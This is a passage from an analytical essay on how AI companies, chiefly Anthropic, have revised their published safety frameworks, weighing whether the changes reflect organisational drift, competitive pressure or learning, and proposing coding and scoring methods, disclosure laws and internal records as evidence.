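Relaxing the promise could therefore reduce hidden drift in the test. Anthropic publicly recorded the removal of the pause commitment, whereas a gradual change in how much evidence staff demanded might never have appeared in any changelog. Karnofsky expected honest Risk Reports to be easier to write once the company no longer faced excessive consequences for reaching certain conclusions. However, an honest result protects people less if the company has to do less about it.

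Anthropic's threshold for AI research partly tests Karnofsky's argument, because after dropping the pause commitment, the company had to judge whether it had reached the threshold. In its public Risk Report for August 2026, Anthropic reported that AI had sped up its research by less than a factor of two. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) compares this with the private version that METR read, which gave a central estimate just below two. Anthropic thought this estimate was more likely to be too high than too low, but said the true figure could plausibly exceed two. METR calculated that one of the company's leading indicators implied a figure of 1.97, and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two".

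METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that the catastrophic risks from Anthropic's mid-July models were low, but called it plausible that those models had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold. METR published the review on 5 November, and Anthropic declared the threshold met five days later.

The November declaration is the kind of decision Karnofsky hoped for, since Anthropic said yes while the evidence from its current models was still uncertain. The August report fits his argument less well. The pause commitment had been gone for about six months, yet the public wording still favoured the reassuring conclusion and left out a doubt that the private version included. This may have resulted from summarising, much as doubts about the O-rings dropped out of NASA's briefings as they got shorter.

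The threshold still has some consequences. In version 3.4 of its policy, Anthropic uses it to define a "highly capable" model, and developing one can oblige the company to delay if it has a clear lead. But Anthropic declared the threshold met in a filing for investors, who might welcome news that a company's research is getting faster. They would have no such reason to welcome news that a model could help someone build a biological weapon, so the declaration is weak evidence of how Anthropic would judge a weapons threshold.

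### A published limit can be in the wrong place

The main objection to this view is that a record of announced changes shows how the stated limit has moved, but the actual safety limit may be somewhere else. If the owner of a bridge raises the posted weight limit from 10 tonnes to 30 and then to 50, drivers can follow every change and still not know that the bridge will fail at 40.

Anthropic has admitted that it cannot locate the boundary for biological weapons. In its post on version 3.0, the company called this a "zone of ambiguity", because its tests can no longer show that the risk is low but can't show that it is high either. It found the same problem with its thresholds more generally. Some models had clearly come close to a threshold, but the science of testing was not good enough to show whether they had crossed it.

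In that zone, a stated limit is a decision about how to act under uncertainty. Anthropic made a sensible decision of this kind in May 2025, when it put strong safeguards in place as a precaution. But that decision doesn't show how much further a model could improve before those safeguards became inadequate. Longer studies may not settle the question in time, because new models keep coming out before the studies are finished.

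Admitting the uncertainty still has some value. NASA's engineers believed they understood the joint and that the secondary O-ring would hold. A company that knows it can't tell where the safety limit is has at least one reason to be careful that they lacked, though it may decide to continue at the same pace.

A stated limit can also require less than it seems to. *The 2025 OpenAI Preparedness Framework does not guarantee any AI risk mitigation practices* (Coggins et al., 2025) examines what OpenAI's April 2025 framework demands, encourages or merely allows, and reaches the conclusion in its title. This is a strict standard, because a company can use a safeguard without guaranteeing it, and OpenAI does use safeguards. The framework's thresholds and requirements are public, but it also leaves the final decision to the company's leadership, so a reader who looks only at the thresholds could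 easily think the limit is firmer than it is.

Much of the evidence about where a company stands is also not public. For METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic gave the evaluators extensive access and let them publish their highest-level conclusions about risk, but it redacted most of the evidence they had found most informative. Anthropic wanted to remove "confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers". This concern is legitimate, because publishing ways to speed up AI research could increase the danger that METR was assessing.

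METR was allowed to say that Anthropic had made redactions, and it published a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss. It also reported that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, and that researchers at both organisations were very uncertain how to combine it. Outsiders therefore have to take much of the measurement on trust, and even full publication might not have shown them where the boundary was.

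People who follow AI safety closely disagree about the risks even when they read the same announcements. In his November essay, Amodei wrote that with the right choices, the risks of AI can become very small. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, complained that Amodei tends to assert that AI will turn out well if everyone does their job, without really arguing for it. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, says the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, thinks making the risk very small would take many years of slower development. A clearer redline from Anthropic is unlikely to change any of their minds.

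### What disclosure laws add

California's Senate Bill 53 requires some of this candour. A large developer that materially changes its framework must publish the new version and a justification within 30 days. The law also forbids developers from making materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risks from their models, unless the statements were reasonable and made in good faith.

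New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect in January 2027, also requires companies to publish safety frameworks and follow them. Gallagher explains that the European Union's Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI places similar obligations on the companies that sign it. The code calls for a changelog that explains how and why a framework has changed, and for the EU's AI Office to have access to the full text. According to GovAI, Anthropic's Risk Reports seem to contain broadly the same information as the quarterly reports California requires and the safety reports expected under the European code.

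A legal duty to explain changes could help with omissions like the one Steven Adler alleged at OpenAI. He said the company's list of changes left out a relaxed testing requirement. Under the California law, a company would have to justify such a change if it was material. The company would first decide whether the change was material, but a regulator could challenge that decision.

These laws do little to control where a company sets its limit. A company could lower its limit every year and still comply, provided it published each version, gave a reason and followed the new rules.

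Rasmussen described an older form of American regulation that also left a lot to companies. Because regulators typically needed six to ten years to write detailed rules, they used a "general duty clause", which required employers to keep workplaces free of recognised hazards that were likely to cause death or serious harm. Rasmussen noted that members of the public worried such laws were too loose and hard to enforce. But while employers could choose how to meet the duty, they could not rewrite it. Under the AI disclosure laws, a developer also writes much of the standard.

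Anthropic complies through its separate Frontier Compliance Framework. In version 3.4 of its Responsible Scaling Policy, Anthropic says it wants to keep the policy focused on its most important measures against catastrophic risk rather than expand it to cover every legal obligation. The policy also uses "catastrophic risk" in a plain sense that may differ from the definitions in particular laws.

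Critics object that this gives legal force to the weaker document. Gallagher, who found no binding safeguards in the compliance framework, notes that Anthropic had endorsed Senate Bill 53, saying it would make all companies explain how they evaluate and reduce risks. An independent audit might not help, because an auditor checking whether Anthropic had followed such an undemanding document would probably conclude that it had.

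If California's law covers Anthropic's separate compliance framework and not its main policy, the company has to publish and justify changes only to the framework. It would then be publishing redlines and explanations for its main policy by choice, and could stop. The law's ban on misleading statements is broader, however, and should cover what the company writes about catastrophic risk in its Risk Reports.

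Anthropic dropped the pause commitment from its voluntary document within about two months of the law taking effect, so keeping the document separate from the law did not keep it strict. There is still a reasonable argument for separation. A company that can be fined for breaking any promise it publishes has a reason to promise less, so a voluntary document might be more ambitious if it stays outside the law.

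Gallagher would prefer that companies not write their own standards. In American financial reporting, a nonprofit board writes the accounting rules and a federal regulator oversees it. Gillian Hadfield and Jack Clark have proposed a comparable system for AI, in which the government would choose the outcomes and license private bodies to compete at developing the technical methods for achieving them. Dean Ball, whom Gallagher also cites, thinks the technology is changing too fast for policymakers to define the best standards, and sees the flexibility of California's law as a strength.

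A standard written by someone else would at least stay the same when a company changed its commitments, so outsiders could measure the changes against it. But the people writing it would face the same ambiguity as Anthropic, probably with less access to the evidence.

### Whether publicity restrains a company

Publishing a limit makes people safer only if it affects what the company does. Karnofsky gives some evidence from inside Anthropic that publishing can have this effect. The company published a report on its ASL-3 safeguards in May 2025. He says that when staff later considered changing the filters or exempting a customer, people often pointed out that they would have to explain the decision in the next update. He thought this discouraged changes that would increase risk while leaving staff some discretion.

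If he is right, the public record understates the effect of publicity, because outsiders see the relaxations that went ahead but not the ones that someone talked a colleague out of. But Karnofsky led the work on the new reporting system, and he doesn't say how many changes it prevented. Expecting to report a change also can't stop people from doing something they don't know they are doing. Nobody had to explain why the same filters were missing from Anthropic's human feedback platforms throughout this period, because nobody had noticed.

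Amodei describes how publicity could also work through recruitment. When someone joins Anthropic because of a responsible practice, he asks them to tell the companies they turned down. He says that once a few candidates have done this, those companies almost always become much more interested in the practice. This is part of what he calls a "Race to the Top", and it depends on candidates knowing what each company does. But if Anthropic publicly drops a practice and still hires the people it wants, its competitors may conclude that they can drop it too.

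Version 3.0 is the clearest evidence on the other side. It openly dropped the pause commitment and drew plenty of public criticism, but none of the four revisions Anthropic has made since then restored the commitment.

That record still lets anyone compare Anthropic's 2023 policy with its current one now, before any disaster like the one Vaughan studied. She could reconstruct NASA's decisions only after seven people had died and a commission had collected the documents. The comparison will make a difference only if someone with influence over the company wants to act on it.

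### The delay of November 2026

Companies can announce moves towards caution as well as relaxations. Mowshowitz wrote in the spring, about version 3.0, that he expected Anthropic to use its competitors' behaviour as a nearly universal excuse for going ahead. He also promised to publicly admit he was wrong if the company ever paused "for an extended period, in a way that is importantly costly".

In November, Amodei announced a pretraining delay of at least six weeks. The AI Futures Project modelled its effect, and Lifland reports that it would postpone dangerous capabilities by a median of only 2 to 3 days, though the group thinks its model slightly underestimates the effect. At that rate, each week of delay postpones them by half a day at most. The effect is small in large part because Anthropic's research continues during the delay, and the company can use what it learns when training begins.

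Lifland was more interested in another of Anthropic's measures. As an experiment, the company will wait 14 days before using a new frontier model to help develop later ones. If it did this throughout the period of rapid progress that the group expects, the forecasting model predicts that AI would become able to fully automate AI research a median of about two weeks later, and nearly all white-collar work about four weeks later. Amodei also proposed a legal waiting period of 60 to 90 days for the whole industry. Lifland estimates that this would delay the two milestones by about two months and three and a half to five months, respectively, generously assuming that the rule started in January 2027 and covered every small improvement to a model.

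These forecasts are highly uncertain, and they cover only timing. If Anthropic used the six weeks to improve security and alignment, as Amodei intended, the public could be considerably safer even if dangerous capabilities arrived almost as soon as they would have otherwise.

It is hard for an outsider to check whether a delay is real. A commenter on StanislavKrym's post asked whether Anthropic might have finished training one set of models and be spending the time on the next stage of work, as it would have done anyway. Another replied that if the delay were a cover for racing ahead, someone would probably blow the whistle. Anthropic has also begun working with embedded evaluators, outside experts with roughly the access of an employee, who are much better placed than the public to tell.

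Taken at face value, the delay is good evidence that people at Anthropic still have some limit in mind. They compared the company's precautions with what they thought the next model required, found them insufficient, and stopped. But no published threshold required them to. In announcing the delay, Amodei referred only to "a higher standard of alignment and security than we had at that time", without saying what that standard was, and the policy stayed at version 3.4. Readers learned that Anthropic had a limit and had acted on it, but not where the limit was, so they will have difficulty telling whether the company applies the same one to the model after next.

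## Which evidence would tell the three explanations apart

Drift, a deliberate response to competition, and a limit that stays in view could all produce the same published revision. To tell these explanations apart, a researcher needs to know what led to the revision and what would make its authors reverse it.

### Matching revisions to events

Barkett and colleagues propose coding whether each change between successive safety frameworks made a commitment stricter or looser, then placing the changes on a timeline with safety incidents and competitive events. Revisions should tend to follow new information about safety if companies are learning, and competitive events if they are normalising deviance. Learning should also qualify or strengthen the capability thresholds, whereas normalisation should make procedures more permissive and entrench provisions about competitors.

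It would help to put former employees' accounts on the same timeline as the revisions. An account from before a revision would be especially useful, because the later argument about that revision could not have influenced its author. But people who resign over safety aren't typical of the staff, and someone who had come to see the changes as normal would have no reason to resign over them.

Anthropic's policy already fits both predictions about content. Its exception for competitors grew from an emergency clause in 2023 into an appendix in 2026, which fits the normalisation explanation. The company also qualified its AI research threshold twice in the five months after version 3.0, as the learning explanation predicts.

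Timing is hard to use as evidence of competitive pressure because competitors act so often. Suppose they release notable models at random, twice a month on average. The chance of at least one release in the 30 days before any given revision is 1 − e⁻², or about 86 per cent. Even if competition had nothing to do with nine revisions, seven or eight of them would typically follow a release within 30 days. A researcher would need to decide in advance which few events ought to matter, such as a competitor dropping a safeguard, and check whether revisions follow those events more often than they follow randomly chosen dates.

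Even if the relaxations matched competitive pressure perfectly, the test could separate learning from erosion but couldn't show whether the people responsible for the erosion understood it. This is because drift and deliberate retreat both follow competition. In drift, people adapt to the pressure without recognising where this leads, while in a deliberate retreat they have decided that they have to keep up with competitors.

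Learning can also lead a company to loosen a rule. In October 2024, Anthropic concluded that early signs of autonomy did not require ASL-3 safeguards after all. A coder who assumed that new safety information always leads to stricter rules would misclassify this case.

### Counting changes across companies

In *Silent Revision*, Zhu (2026) carried out part of this programme by tracing 710 commitments through twelve pairs of successive frameworks from seven companies. Zhu counted a change as material if it altered, for example, what a commitment covered, what triggered it or how strongly it bound the company. Of 306 material changes to existing commitments, 75 per cent weakened the commitment, removed it, or moved it to a companion document or a list of non-binding recommendations.

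Zhu also found that for 64 per cent of material changes, someone who read only the company's own account of the revision would not learn of both the change and its direction. This is a strict standard, and in about half of those cases the company had at least mentioned the general kind of commitment that changed. In the other half, 30 per cent of all material changes, it had not mentioned even the general kind.

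These figures leave out xAI, which published no account of its revisions. Counting all 88 of its material changes as undisclosed would raise the strict figure from 64 to 71 per cent.

The results make version 3.0 of Anthropic's policy look less transparent than it does in the public argument about it. Anthropic explained the main retreat at length, but readers had to find many smaller ones themselves. Zhu found 86 material changes in version 3.0, and Anthropic's account did not identify 27 of them even in general terms. One of these removed a commitment to maintain a list of other capabilities that might need stronger safeguards.

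Companies were also less open about weakening commitments than about strengthening them. By the strict standard, they failed to identify 70 per cent of the weakenings and 52 per cent of the strengthenings. Zhu argues that structural secrecy can't explain this difference, because an organisation that loses track of its changes should lose track of both kinds equally. Zhu thinks the difference fits better with decoupling, a sociological term for a gap between the formal structure an organisation displays and what it does.

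That doesn't rule out drift, because structural secrecy is only one part of Vaughan's account. People who no longer see a weaker rule as a loss have little reason to list it in a changelog, though they may well remember to include a new report they spent months designing. Zhu makes no claim about motive and notes that changelog writers may simply be keen on the new measures.

An unusual weakness of the study is that Claude models did the first round of coding and all the independent checks, and Zhu was the only human who coded the changes. In a sample of 50 commitments, two other Claude models agreed closely with Zhu's final codes on whether each commitment had become weaker, but less closely on whether the company had announced the change. Zhu also did not code the companies' reasons or match revisions to competitors' moves, so the half of the proposed test that concerns causes has not been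 done.

### Testing for recognition and reversal

To tell drift from deliberate retreat, a researcher would need evidence of what people recognised at the time and what would make them reverse course.

| Evidence | If it is drift | If it is a response to competition | If the limit remains in view |
|---|---|---|---|
| How authors describe the change | As routine or as an improvement | As a loss worth accepting | As a move from one stated limit to another |
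| Staff see the total change since the first version | They are surprised | They already knew | They already knew, and can say where the limit is now |
| Internal records | Nobody raised the danger, or people called it normal | People weighed the danger against falling behind | People compared the danger with the limit |
| New but ambiguous signs of danger | People explain them away | Little changes while competitors carry on | The company tightens its rules or stops |
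| Competitors become more careful | Little changes unless the pressure eases | The company restores what it relaxed | Little changes |

Anthropic and Karnofsky both wrote that version 3.0 gave up firm commitments, which is evidence that they recognised a departure. Neither estimated how much protection the public would lose. Stronger evidence would be a statement that the company now expects to release some models it would previously have held back, with an estimate of the added risk.

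When a company names what is lost by relaxing a commitment, that is stronger evidence of deliberate retreat if drifting companies rarely do the same. Suppose an outsider starts by thinking drift and deliberate retreat equally likely. If companies name the loss 80 per cent of the time when they retreat deliberately and 20 per cent of the time when they drift, a named loss raises the probability of deliberate retreat to 80 per cent. But critics read these documents closely, so even a drifting company might acknowledge a loss to pre-empt a complaint. If drifting companies did so half the time, the probability would rise only to about 62 per cent.

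To test whether the people who approve its revisions would be surprised by the total change, a company could ask them to write down from memory what the first version required, then show them the original. A better test would randomly assign half of them to compare the newest version with the previous one and the other half to compare it with the first. If the second group objected much more often, the approvers' baseline had probably moved with each revision.

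New employees would be a poor choice for this experiment, since they might be surprised just from never having read the 2023 policy. Longtime employees might have misunderstood that policy, because some people at Anthropic apparently thought the original promise to pause was binding. They could then be surprised even if they had kept track of later changes.

An internal paper that set out the danger of a relaxation, compared it with the alternatives and recommended going ahead would be strong evidence of a deliberate choice. It would be weaker evidence if it was written after the decision, since people can produce good reasons for things they have already done. Missing records are harder to interpret. Perhaps nobody thought of the danger, or perhaps people avoided writing about it in case a court later read it.

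Anthropic probably has some useful records. Under version 3.4 of its policy, it must give the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust the internal feedback on each Risk Report. It must also commission an outside review about once a year, but this covers "procedural compliance, not substantive outcomes". The reviewer could confirm that the board had approved a revision and never ask whether anyone had discussed the danger.

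A researcher could examine whether companies restore a commitment when evidence of danger grows but competitors are no more careful than before, and whether they do so when competitors become more careful but the danger stays the same. If companies restored commitments only in the second case, competition would be the better explanation. The evidence of danger should be ambiguous, because even drifting organisations respond to an obvious threat, as NASA did with the cracked fuel duct.

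Anthropic has written part of this test into its policy, since both situations in which it must delay depend on what its competitors are doing. If Anthropic restored a firm duty to delay while its competitors carried on as before, that would count against the competitive explanation, but restoring it only after a law bound everyone would count in favour. The first trial came in November 2026, when Anthropic declared its AI research threshold met and then paused releases, as Zinner and Eadicicco reported, but restored none of the commitments it had relaxed.

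### Nine revisions, coded

We can try the method on a small sample, made up of Anthropic's eight revisions from version 2.0 to version 3.4 and OpenAI's revision of April 2025. In the table, "direction" refers to the company's promises, not its current safeguards. "Learning" is included as a possible explanation because Barkett and colleagues contrast it with normalisation. A question mark means a second coder could reasonably disagree.

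| Revision | Direction | Company's stated reason | Disclosure | Explanation favoured |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic 2.0, October 2024 | Looser? | Fixed tests and detailed rules were too rigid | Itemised changelog that leaves out the wider competitor clause | Learning or drift? |
| Anthropic 2.1, March 2025 | Mixed? | Dangerous abilities don't arrive in neat groups | Changelog; web summary leaves out the dropped promise | Unclear |
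| Anthropic 2.2, May 2025 | Looser | Theft by insiders adds little to the risk at this threshold | Redline and changelog | Limit in view? |
| Anthropic 3.0, February 2026 | Looser | If one company pauses alone, the least careful set the pace | Long post, no redline | Response to competition |
| Anthropic 3.1, April 2026 | Mixed? | Readers had found unclear wording | Redline and changelog | Limit in view? |
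| Anthropic 3.2, April 2026 | Tighter | None given | Redline and changelog | Limit in view? |
| Anthropic 3.3, May 2026 | Mixed? | The weapons threshold should match the threat better | Redline and changelog | Unclear |
| Anthropic 3.4, July 2026 | Mixed? | The research threshold was hard to define; some information was too sensitive to share widely | Redline and itemised changelog | Learning? |
| OpenAI, April 2025 | Looser? | Lessons from testing and outside experts; for one clause, competitors' releases | Post with an incomplete list | Response to competition? |

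Only version 3.0 has a firm explanation. It is also the only revision whose main stated reason was competition, so the stated reasons suggest that these companies were mostly learning. But the companies wrote those reasons and have an incentive to present a convenient change as something they learned.

Whether version 2.0 counts as looser depends on the coding method. Zhu counted 47 commitments that became weaker, 10 that became stronger and 22 new ones, which supports "looser". Someone who gave more weight to Anthropic's new duty to show that a model was far from each threshold could code the same revision as mixed. The reason for the revision is equally uncertain. The longer testing interval could be a step in a drift or an ordinary correction, while a coder who thought the competitor clause was the most important change would attribute the revision to competition.

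The public reasoning and the redline for version 2.2 suggest that Anthropic was still aware of its limit. A second coder might put more weight on the date, which was just before Anthropic first had to meet the standard.

Publication let outsiders help clarify a limit in version 3.1. In its account of the revision, Anthropic said that readers of version 3.0 had noticed two places where the wording could be clearer, one of which was the AI research threshold. But Anthropic chose the reading that is usually harder to reach, a doubling of overall progress, so another coder could call the change a relaxation. Zhu found five material changes in this revision. The redline marked all five, but the written summaries failed to identify one of them and described another only in general terms.

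Anthropic changed the same threshold again in version 3.4, saying in the changelog that the threshold had "proven difficult to operationalize". Four months later it declared the threshold met, so the change had not put the limit out of its models' reach. This is some evidence against drift and the reason for coding this revision as learning.

OpenAI's announcement mentions competitors only in connection with one clause. Zhu found that 30 commitments became weaker and 2 became stronger, and many of the weaker ones were unrelated to that clause. For example, OpenAI had promised to "continue to enable external research and government access", but the new version left outside evaluation to the company's discretion. OpenAI's list of changes didn't mention this. A coder who gave each commitment equal weight would have little reason to choose competition as the main explanation.

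The number of relaxations among the nine revisions ranges from two, if no mixed or uncertain revision counts as looser, to eight, if all of them do. Several of the explanations could also change without anyone making an obvious mistake. To make such a study more reliable, researchers would need to set their coding rules in advance and have at least two people code each change independently, preferably without knowing the company or the date.

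### Scoring whole frameworks

Another approach is to score each version of a framework. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) assessed twelve companies against 65 criteria adapted from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. It scored each criterion from 0 to 100 per cent and weighted four areas equally: identifying risks, analysing them, treating them and governing the process.

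The median score was 18 per cent. Anthropic came first with 34 per cent, just ahead of OpenAI with 33, and Cohere came last with 8. Stelling and colleagues then combined the best scores that any company had achieved on each criterion. A framework with all of these practices would score 54 per cent, three times the median. Each practice already appears in some company's framework, so low scores don't simply reflect a lack of ideas. But one company might not be able to carry out all of them at once.

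On 16 of the 65 criteria, a company outside the five that the researchers regarded as the frontier scored best. Such companies may find it easier to make ambitious promises because they face less pressure to carry them out, which would fit the competitive explanation. But two frontier companies had the highest overall scores, so competition evidently doesn't push every framework down to the same level.

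All twelve companies scored below 25 per cent on defining how much risk they would accept in terms an outsider could verify. This is a problem for the view that announcements keep the safety limit visible, because words like "severe" and "acceptable" can stay in a policy for years while the people applying them become more tolerant of risk.

Stelling and colleagues scored version 2.2 of Anthropic's policy. Anyone could score other versions, such as 1.0 and 3.4, with the same criteria and weights to measure the change. Stelling and colleagues also rescored two other companies that revised their frameworks during the study. xAI lost points because it had replaced "would" with "may" in several places and dropped a commitment to outside testing of its safeguards. Google DeepMind lost points partly for vaguer thresholds. Its threshold for AI research had given a doubling of the 2020 to 2024 pace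 as an example, but the new version referred only to "historical rates". According to Zhu, Google DeepMind said it had "sharpened" its capability levels.

An overall score can hide weaker commitments in one area if those in another get stronger. Anthropic's version 2.2 scored 26 per cent for identifying risks, 21 for analysing them, 41 for treating them and 49 for governance, an average of about 34. Suppose a later version fell to 29 for treatment and rose to 61 for governance. The average would be the same, even though the company had replaced promises about safeguards with promises about oversight. Many people had a similar worry about version 3.0, so researchers should publish the change in each area as well as the total.

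The scores also measure what a company has written, which may differ from what it does. Stelling and colleagues note that xAI released Grok 4 without a model card, despite having promised to share its evaluation results. A company can earn points for having a threshold even if the threshold is too high to be useful. Firm promises earn more points than discretionary ones, so a company that replaced an impossible promise with an honest statement of what it could do would probably lose points while its safeguards stayed the same. Neither the old score nor the new one would show whether anyone had recognised the danger.

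### Evidence that companies would have to supply

Any study of published revisions is limited to the documents that companies choose to publish. Zhu found nine files that companies had replaced under the same name or at the same address without a new version number, and two of the replacements were material. Researchers can catch some of these by saving copies. But saved copies don't show whether a company has begun to interpret unchanged text more loosely, or whether its safeguards have stopped working without anyone noticing. The sample therefore contains too many announced changes and too few of the cases in which drift is most likely.

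Nine revisions from two companies are also too few for a statistical test, especially since they aren't independent. Anthropic made version 3.1 because of the wording of version 3.0, and one company's competitor clause may lead another to write its own. More revisions will help, but they won't show what the people who approved them were thinking.

Two of Barkett and colleagues' recommendations for preventing drift would also produce some of the missing evidence. They want companies to document formal safety objections and answer them in writing, outside the chain of managers under pressure to release a model. They also want companies to hold a pre-mortem before each release, in which staff imagine the model has caused a disaster and work out which decisions could have led to it. If a company did the same before each policy revision, a reviewer could later check whether staff had foreseen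 the danger.

A company could also state, with each relaxation, what finding would make it restore the old rule. With version 2.2, for example, Anthropic could have said that it would bring sophisticated insiders back into the standard if theft by an employee turned out to be a likely route to misuse. An outside reviewer with access to incident reports could then check whether the condition had been met and what the company did about it.
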